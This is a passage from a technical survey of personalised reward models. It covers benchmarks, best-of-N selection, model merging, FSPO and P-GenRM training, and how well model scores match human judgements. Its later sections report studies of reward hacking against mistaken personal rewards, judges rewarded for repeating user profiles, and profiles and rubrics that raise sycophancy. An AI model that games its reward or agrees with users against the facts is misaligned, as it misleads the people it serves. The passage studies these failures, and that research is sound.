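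Ma and colleagues also tested whether writing style gave away the chosen response. Simple classifiers given only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of", or measures such as sentence length, identified it 61–65% of the time. They had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own data, but several reward models did little better on some subjects, such as GPT-5.1, which scored 65.5% on arts and entertainment. But rewording every response changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, which suggests that those models were mostly responding to content.

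### Correlation with later performance

A benchmark is more useful if reward models that score well on it also lead to better responses. Ma and colleagues used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a small language model, and separately to train that language model. Another model then scored the resulting responses against the users' rubrics.

The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for picking responses and 0.37 for training. The filtered Chatbot Arena and PRISM data gave correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. Six models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark reliably predicts later performance. With six, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. A random ranking would match or exceed 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

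The paper defends the rankings on the grounds that each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs per subject. That makes each model's accuracy fairly precise, but the correlations still cover only six models. The relationship is also weak. InternLM2-1.8B, for example, had the lowest benchmark accuracy of the six but came second in both practical tests. None of the six reward models was given a user's profile, so the correlations apply only to shared models.

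### Raw profiles and inferred rubrics

To test whether profiles help, Ma and colleagues first added the user's earlier posts to the input of existing reward models. Accuracy fell, which they attribute to the models never having seen such text in training. They then trained a separate model to infer a likely rubric from the question and profile, using LaMP-QA's roughly 24,000 training questions, for which the true rubrics are known. Giving these inferred rubrics to the reward models restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level without a profile.

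Part of this improvement may not come from personalisation. A model trained on thousands of rubrics could predict from the question alone that someone asking about a supervisor wants advice about talking to that person. The right controls would be a rubric writer given the question but not the profile, and one given another user's profile.

Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of reward model on filtered Chatbot Arena data, with and without a written persona based on each user's past questions. They then tested the models on their own benchmark. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three subjects.

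| Method | 3B, no persona | 3B, persona | 8B, no persona | 8B, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

The persona helped four of the five methods with the 8-billion-parameter (8B) language model but only two with the 3-billion-parameter (3B) one. An ordinary reward model on the 3B model, without a persona, had the best average. The ordinary reward model scored 11 points lower on the 8B model, which suggests that training problems outweighed any effect of the persona. The control is also unclear because, according to the paper's appendix, the version without a persona still received some context about the user. The methods also had to be adapted, since the benchmark has one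 question per user and no past comparisons. PAL, for example, predicted a user's prototype weights from their posts instead of fitting the weights to choices.

In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the model an explicit persona, so it doesn't have to infer preferences. They expanded 20 real profiles into 1,700 invented ones and selected 200 for the benchmark, which has 8,298 pairs of responses. Nine evaluators chose the response that was more helpful and better suited to the persona. Each easy pair contains a response they had chosen and a generic or poorly matched one. The other pairs contain responses of similar quality, and the researchers labelled these pairs medium or hard based on how much the evaluators agreed.

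Tao and colleagues tested models with the persona, with relevant items retrieved from the user's past data, and with no information about the user. The persona improved accuracy considerably, but the retrieved items did not improve it at all. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding that reward models make poor use of raw posts. Both results suggest that the difficult step is working out a person's preferences from their history.

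Some choices remained hard even when models were given the persona. The table shows the accuracy of three such models on questions tailored to that persona.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 76.5% | 69.1% |
| INF-ORM, a 70B reward model | 85.2% | 75.9% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Reward, an 8B reward model | 74.7% | 72.2% | 67.6% |

The reward models fell furthest behind on the easy pairs, where a mismatch with the persona should be most obvious. They may have made little use of the persona and scored general quality instead. The low scores on hard pairs partly reflect disagreement among the evaluators, so 100% would be an unrealistic target. The evaluators were also judging on behalf of invented people, so *PersonaFeedback* tests whether a model can apply a description as other people would, but not whether the description would predict a real user's choices.

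## Using a personal reward to choose or train responses

A user sees the response that a reward score helped to select or produce, but not the score itself. The simplest way to use the score is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N candidate responses, the personalised reward model scores each one for the user, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

Suppose Ana and Ben both ask how to take up running, and the reward has two features, brevity and depth. Ana's weights are (0.8, 0.2) and Ben's are (0.2, 0.8). A shared model uses the average, (0.5, 0.5).

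| Candidate | Brevity | Depth | Ana's reward | Ben's reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three-line plan | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| B: weekly schedule with reasons | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| C: short plan with some reasons | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| D: general encouragement | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Ana receives A and Ben receives B, while the shared model would give both C. Each user's personal choice is worth 0.4 more to them than C, so under the Bradley-Terry formula they would prefer it about 60% of the time. If the language model had written only C and D, both users would have received C and the personal weights would have made no difference.

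Other methods change how likely the language model is to write each response. The usual aim is a high personal reward without moving far from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which means maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The model that does this best is

$$\pi_u(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_u(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

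If the original model is equally likely to write A and C, then with β = 0.2 the ideal model for Ana writes A about e² = 7.4 times as often as C.

Steering approximates this model during generation, for example by scoring several possible next passages and continuing from a high-scoring one. The reward model then has to score unfinished text, although it was trained on complete responses. Another kind of steering, which takes less compute, puts a description of the user in the prompt, as in the PLUS experiment with a 72% win rate. Training instead changes the language model's parameters. A developer can train a separate model for each user, merge models trained for different preferences, or train one model that takes any user's history as input.

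| Method | Work for each new user | Extra work for each response |
|---|---|---|
| Best of N | Infer the personal reward | Write and score N candidates |
| Steering by reward | Infer the personal reward | Score partial text repeatedly |
| Merging | Infer weights and average the models | None, but the merged model must be loaded |
| Separate model | A training run and a stored model | None, but the user's model must be loaded |
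| One model that reads histories | Store the history | Process a longer prompt |

### Merging models for one user

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer the merging weights from a user's comparisons. Their method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, starts with a library of 16 to 29 expert models, each trained to raise one named reward. For comparison i, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two responses on every reward, rescaled so that the largest entry is 1 or −1. The probability that the user picks the first response is

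$$\sigma\big(w^\top d_i/\tau\big)$$

where the weights w are non-negative and sum to one, and a smaller τ means more decisive choices. Bayes' rule turns the comparisons into a distribution over w, and the merged model uses its mean:

$$\theta_u = \sum_t \hat w_t\,\theta_t$$

A user who has made no comparisons gets an equally weighted average of all the experts. A few comparisons move those weights only part of the way from equal, much as in shrinkage.

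In the tests, language models played users based on written descriptions, supplied the comparisons and judged the results. The table shows the share of decided contests that Bayesian Pairwise Merging won after 100 and 500 comparisons per user.

| Opponent | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge | 91.7%, 88.4% | 77.1%, 78.7% | 64.3%, 76.1% |
| Best of 8 | 82.5%, 85.1% | 67.6%, 69.4% | 56.8%, 67.1% |
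| Merge with maximum-likelihood weights | 28.4%, 43.9% | 44.7%, 45.4% | 43.4%, 46.3% |
| Separate model trained for each user | 37.9%, 57.6% | 7.9%, 16.0% | 36.1%, 49.0% |

Merging clearly adapted the model to the individual user, because it beat the equal merge on every task. It also saves a training run, but training a separate model usually worked better, particularly for captions. The result against best-of-8 is harder to interpret because that system used a different reward model, fitted to the same comparisons. The gap may therefore come from the reward model rather than from how the system used it. Running best-of-8 with the weights from Bayesian Pairwise Merging would show whether it does.

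Simulated users also liked the results of the Bayesian average less than those of ordinary maximum-likelihood weights on all three tasks, although the Bayesian weights varied less from one sample of 100 comparisons to another. This is possibly because the Bayesian average spreads the merge over many experts and dilutes the ones that matter. In the only human test, one of the researchers judged captions in two assigned roles and, in each role, preferred the model fitted to it.

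### Training on P-GenRM's scores

Zhang and colleagues used P-GenRM to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the filtered Chatbot Arena data. They trained one with GRPO, which reinforced the responses that P-GenRM scored highest for the user. They trained the other with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which made the model more likely to write responses like the one P-GenRM labelled as better in each pair. Each trained model then received a user's past choices and wrote a response to suit that user. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated from 1 to 5 how well the response suited the user.

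| Model | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 2.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untuned | 3.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, untuned | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO with P-GenRM | 3.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO with P-GenRM | 3.35 |

All three judges rated the GRPO model above the untuned 70B model, by 0.17 to 0.24 points. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, but they cover only the variation between five repeated evaluations, not the variation from using other users or another training run.

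The comparison with larger models does not isolate the effect of the personal reward, because only the small models had extra training. A fair comparison would train the same 8B model on the same prompts with a shared reward model. Another control would give P-GenRM a different user's history during training. If either control also reached about 3.35, the gain would come from better responses in general. The users would also have to judge the responses, since language models gave all the ratings.

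### FSPO's approach without a separate reward model

The formula for the ideal personalised model also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r_u(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_u(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The last term cancels when two responses answer the same prompt, so a language model's own probabilities can serve as a reward. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, use this to train one model that reads a few of a user's comparisons and then answers a new prompt. Let h be how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response, minus the same quantity for the rejected one. Their main version minimises

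$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β = 0.25, the target is h = 2. Widening the gap beyond that brings no benefit, which makes the model less likely to fit any single comparison too strongly. Adapting to a new user requires no training because their comparisons go into the prompt.

Singh and colleagues generated over a million comparisons from simulated users. For general questions, they invented 1,500 people who varied in age, region and gender. A language model listed different viewpoints on each question, then wrote a response from each, so that the responses differed in substance. When a person's description was too vague to determine which response they would prefer, GPT-4o picked one at random and added a detail to the description that would explain the choice. This made the simulated users much more consistent than real people.

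FSPO's headline win rate with simulated users is 87% against the original Llama 3.2 3B model, which had no information about the user. This is an average over three tasks: writing reviews in a user's style, explaining things at a user's level of education, and answering general questions. On general questions alone, FSPO won 82.6% of contests, or 90.3% if it first wrote a description of the user. The original model won 90.9% without further training when given the user's true description. A baseline labelled IPO, apparently the same kind of training without the users' comparisons, won 72.4%, so more than half of FSPO's advantage over the original model may not have come from personalisation.

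FSPO's human study recruited 50 people, evenly split across genders and continents. They first compared some pairs of responses, then chose between a personalised response and a baseline on new questions. There were 11 questions. FSPO won 68.2% of the time against the original model and 72.3% against a model trained to imitate the varied responses in the training data, for a reported average of 70%. This is stronger evidence than a language model's verdict, because the people judging had supplied the preferences. But neither baseline had learned from comparisons, so some of the gain could come from qualities that most people like. PReF's human study, with a win rate of 67%, has a similar limitation. Showing participants responses based on another person's comparisons would reveal how much of the gain came from personalisation.

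### How well scores match human ratings

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) report that people rate personalised responses less highly than language models do. They extracted facts and preferences from WildChat users' real conversations and paired them with new prompts. Five language models each wrote a generic response and a personalised one. The personalised responses used only details that at least two of three annotators considered relevant. The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised responses to be no better than the generic ones.

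Every language model tested as a judge gave higher ratings than the annotators did. Some rated responses higher just for mentioning a detail from the user's profile, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", while the annotators were almost indifferent to this. A model trained against one of these judges could raise its score by repeating the user's profile.

Reward models trained on the annotators' ratings did no better than the best of these judges, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. Disagreement among the annotators explains some of the shortfall, since their ratings had a correlation of only 0.325 with one another. If their errors are independent, a perfect model of what they agree on would have a correlation of about √0.325 = 0.57 with one annotator's ratings and 0.77 with the average of three, both well above what the trained models reached.

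Best-of-N improves responses less when the reward model's scores correlate weakly with the user's true reward. If the two are normally distributed with correlation ρ, picking the highest-scoring of 16 candidates improves the true reward by 1.77ρ standard deviations on average. With ρ = 0.3, this gain is 0.53 standard deviations, although the chosen candidate's score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Using 100 candidates would raise the gain in true reward only to 0.75.

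However, the annotators were rating responses meant for somebody else, so they may have missed a detail that the user would have valued or approved of one the user would have found intrusive. Zhang, Liu and August conclude that the person receiving the response should ideally judge it. Their results show that a single reward model predicts these annotators' opinions poorly, but they don't show how well a personal reward model would predict each user's opinions.

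### Acting on a mistaken profile

Suppose Ana's past choices all happened to be short, and her true weights are (0.4, 0.6) rather than the profile's (0.8, 0.2). Candidate A is then worth 1.2 to her and C is worth 2.0, so choosing A loses her 0.8. If the profile were right, choosing A would gain her 0.4. The profile would therefore have to be right more than two-thirds of the time to be worth using here.

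Training can make an error in the personal reward worse, because the model is no longer limited to a few ordinary candidates and can learn to write whatever the mistaken reward scores highest. Cai and colleagues warn that this kind of reward hacking may be more serious for personal rewards, which are learned from little feedback. The penalty β limits how far training can change the model, but it also limits useful personalisation.

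Checking the profile is a more direct remedy. Zhang, Liu and August found that language models often infer lasting traits from thin evidence, for instance by recording that someone "is learning French" after one request for a translation. This overgeneralisation accounted for 53.9% of the extracted statements that annotators were unsure about. A small classifier trained on the annotators' judgements caught 92.6% of the problematic statements, though about four in ten of the statements it flagged were sound. In a test on 250 statements, having the flagged ones revised raised the acceptance rate from 58% to over 90%. The annotators could see the conversations but were not the users, so they could judge whether a statement fit the evidence but not whether it was true.

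### Rewarding agreement

A user who likes being agreed with may teach a personal reward model to favour agreement, even when the user is wrong. Researchers call such inappropriate agreement sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 language models on 3,298 messages, each written to invite agreement with a doubtful claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the simulated user just before the message raised the rate of sycophancy by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile barely changed the rate, so the increase did not come simply from adding text about a person.

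In the same study, Chatbot Arena users preferred the more agreeable response 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time. This gap was 8.6 points overall but 23.4 points when the user's claim was moral or interpersonal and invalid. In Community Alignment, the gap was only 1.5 points overall and slightly negative for such claims. A personal reward fitted to Chatbot Arena votes could therefore encourage sycophancy by valuing agreement for its own sake.

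Written rubrics can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views". After GRPO training on rubrics like this, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 37.9% after training with a neutral judge and 36.9% with rubrics favouring the opposite of each value. The effect is modest, and the researchers had selected values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions. The experiment used the same rubric for every user, but P-GenRM could write a similar one for somebody who seems to want support.

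Whether personalisation makes a model more compliant depends on the setting and the model. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models the profiles of simulated users. When users asked for personal advice, the personalised response was more emotionally validating than the generic one in 65.8% of pairs, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8%. In debates, the personalised response was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of pairs. When one model was tested with repeated objections, a profile alone did not make it abandon its position significantly more often, but objections based on the user's personal experience did. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that storing a user profile was associated with more agreement in several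 models, but found no increase in GPT 5.1.

These experiments put profiles in the prompt, so they do not measure what happens when a developer trains on a personal reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proposed leaving the profile out when a question calls for correction, but did not test this. Zhang, Liu and August trained a related filter, a small model that decides which facts about a user should affect a response. Annotators agreed with 61% of its selections, up from 27%, but nobody checked whether the filter reduced sycophancy. *OP-Bench* (2026) has suitable questions for that test, including ones that invite a model to accept false facts or confirm memories it does not have.

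Singh and colleagues limited FSPO to topics such as travel and avoided political and moral values. They state that the method does nothing to prevent echo chambers.

### Weakened safety

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured how personalisation affects a reward model's other abilities. They started from a reward model that performed well on safety and reasoning, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each user's comparisons. They tested the model before and after fine-tuning on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better response in chat, reasoning and safety examples.

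The users came from three datasets: five Reddit TLDR annotators, eight simulated PersonalLLM users, and six simulated users from *Personalized Soups*. On Reddit TLDR, safety and reasoning stayed about the same, and the models hardly improved at predicting the annotators' choices. On the two simulated datasets, prediction improved considerably, but safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. Dong and colleagues call this loss a "personalization tax".

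The *Personalized Soups* users differ only in their preferred expertise, level of detail and style, so the reward model may have become worse at judging safety because it was fine-tuned on unrelated preferences, not because users wanted anything unsafe. Fine-tuning one shared model on everyone's comparisons would show whether the loss comes from personalisation or from fine-tuning on narrow data. RewardBench also tests only the reward model, so it doesn't show whether a language model trained with that reward model would write dangerous responses.

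A shared safety score could prevent the personal reward from overriding safety, provided that it acts as a limit and not as one more term in a sum. Suppose an unsafe response has a personal reward of 5 and a safety score of 0, while a safe response has 2 and 1. Adding twice the safety score to the personal reward gives 5 and 4, so the unsafe response wins. The alternative is

$$\max_y\ r_u(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x,y)\ge c$$

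where s is the same for every user. With c = 0.5, the unsafe response is ruled out however high its personal reward.

Cai and colleagues suggest, but do not test, combining a personal reward with a shared safety filter. Related work on agents that take sequences of actions develops the same idea. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses safety labels to define which behaviour is allowed, then optimises for preferences within those limits. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) instead infers the limits from what all users avoid, despite their other differences.

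Safety filters also make mistakes, and an unsafe response is more likely to get through when there are many candidates. If a filter independently misses each unsafe response with a probability of 1%, and all 16 candidates are unsafe, the chance that at least one gets through is about 15%. Tests of a filter should therefore measure safety after selection or training, not just the filter's accuracy on ordinary text.

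### Users with unusual preferences

To see who benefits, Dong and colleagues also compared each user's choices with the majority vote and classed anyone who agreed less than half the time as a minority user. One of the eight PersonalLLM users, User 8, agreed only 33% of the time. A shared reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, a separate model captured them, and a joint model with a learned embedding for each user captured them only partly. Average accuracy alone would not have shown the joint model's weakness, because it had the best average, up to 6% above the separate models.

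The separate models in this study learned from far more comparisons than a new user could supply, so they are not a solution for new users. For new users with 30 to 300 comparisons, copying the reward model of the most similar existing user was only marginally better than using a shared model. However, the dataset had only eight simulated users, so a new user might not have had a close match. GPO did much better than copying and came close to models trained on a user's full data.

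For users in the training data, PAFO's combination of specialist models helped the minority without hurting the majority, though this test also used simulated users. A developer can at least report accuracy for each user and return to the shared model for anyone whose personal model does worse.

### Private traits

Past choices can reveal a user's religion, health or politics, and a persona puts these inferences into words. P-GenRM also uses similar users' past prompts and choices to score responses for one user, so displaying its reasoning to explain a score could reveal something another user wrote.

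Keeping each person's data on their own device reduces what the developer collects. Kim and colleagues' federated experiment shows that this can work for Reddit TLDR annotators without an obvious loss of accuracy, but they did not test whether someone could recover private information from the trained model. Zhang, Liu and August recommend letting users control what a system remembers and when it uses it. Deleting a sentence from a written persona would keep it out of later prompts but would not undo any training that had already used it.
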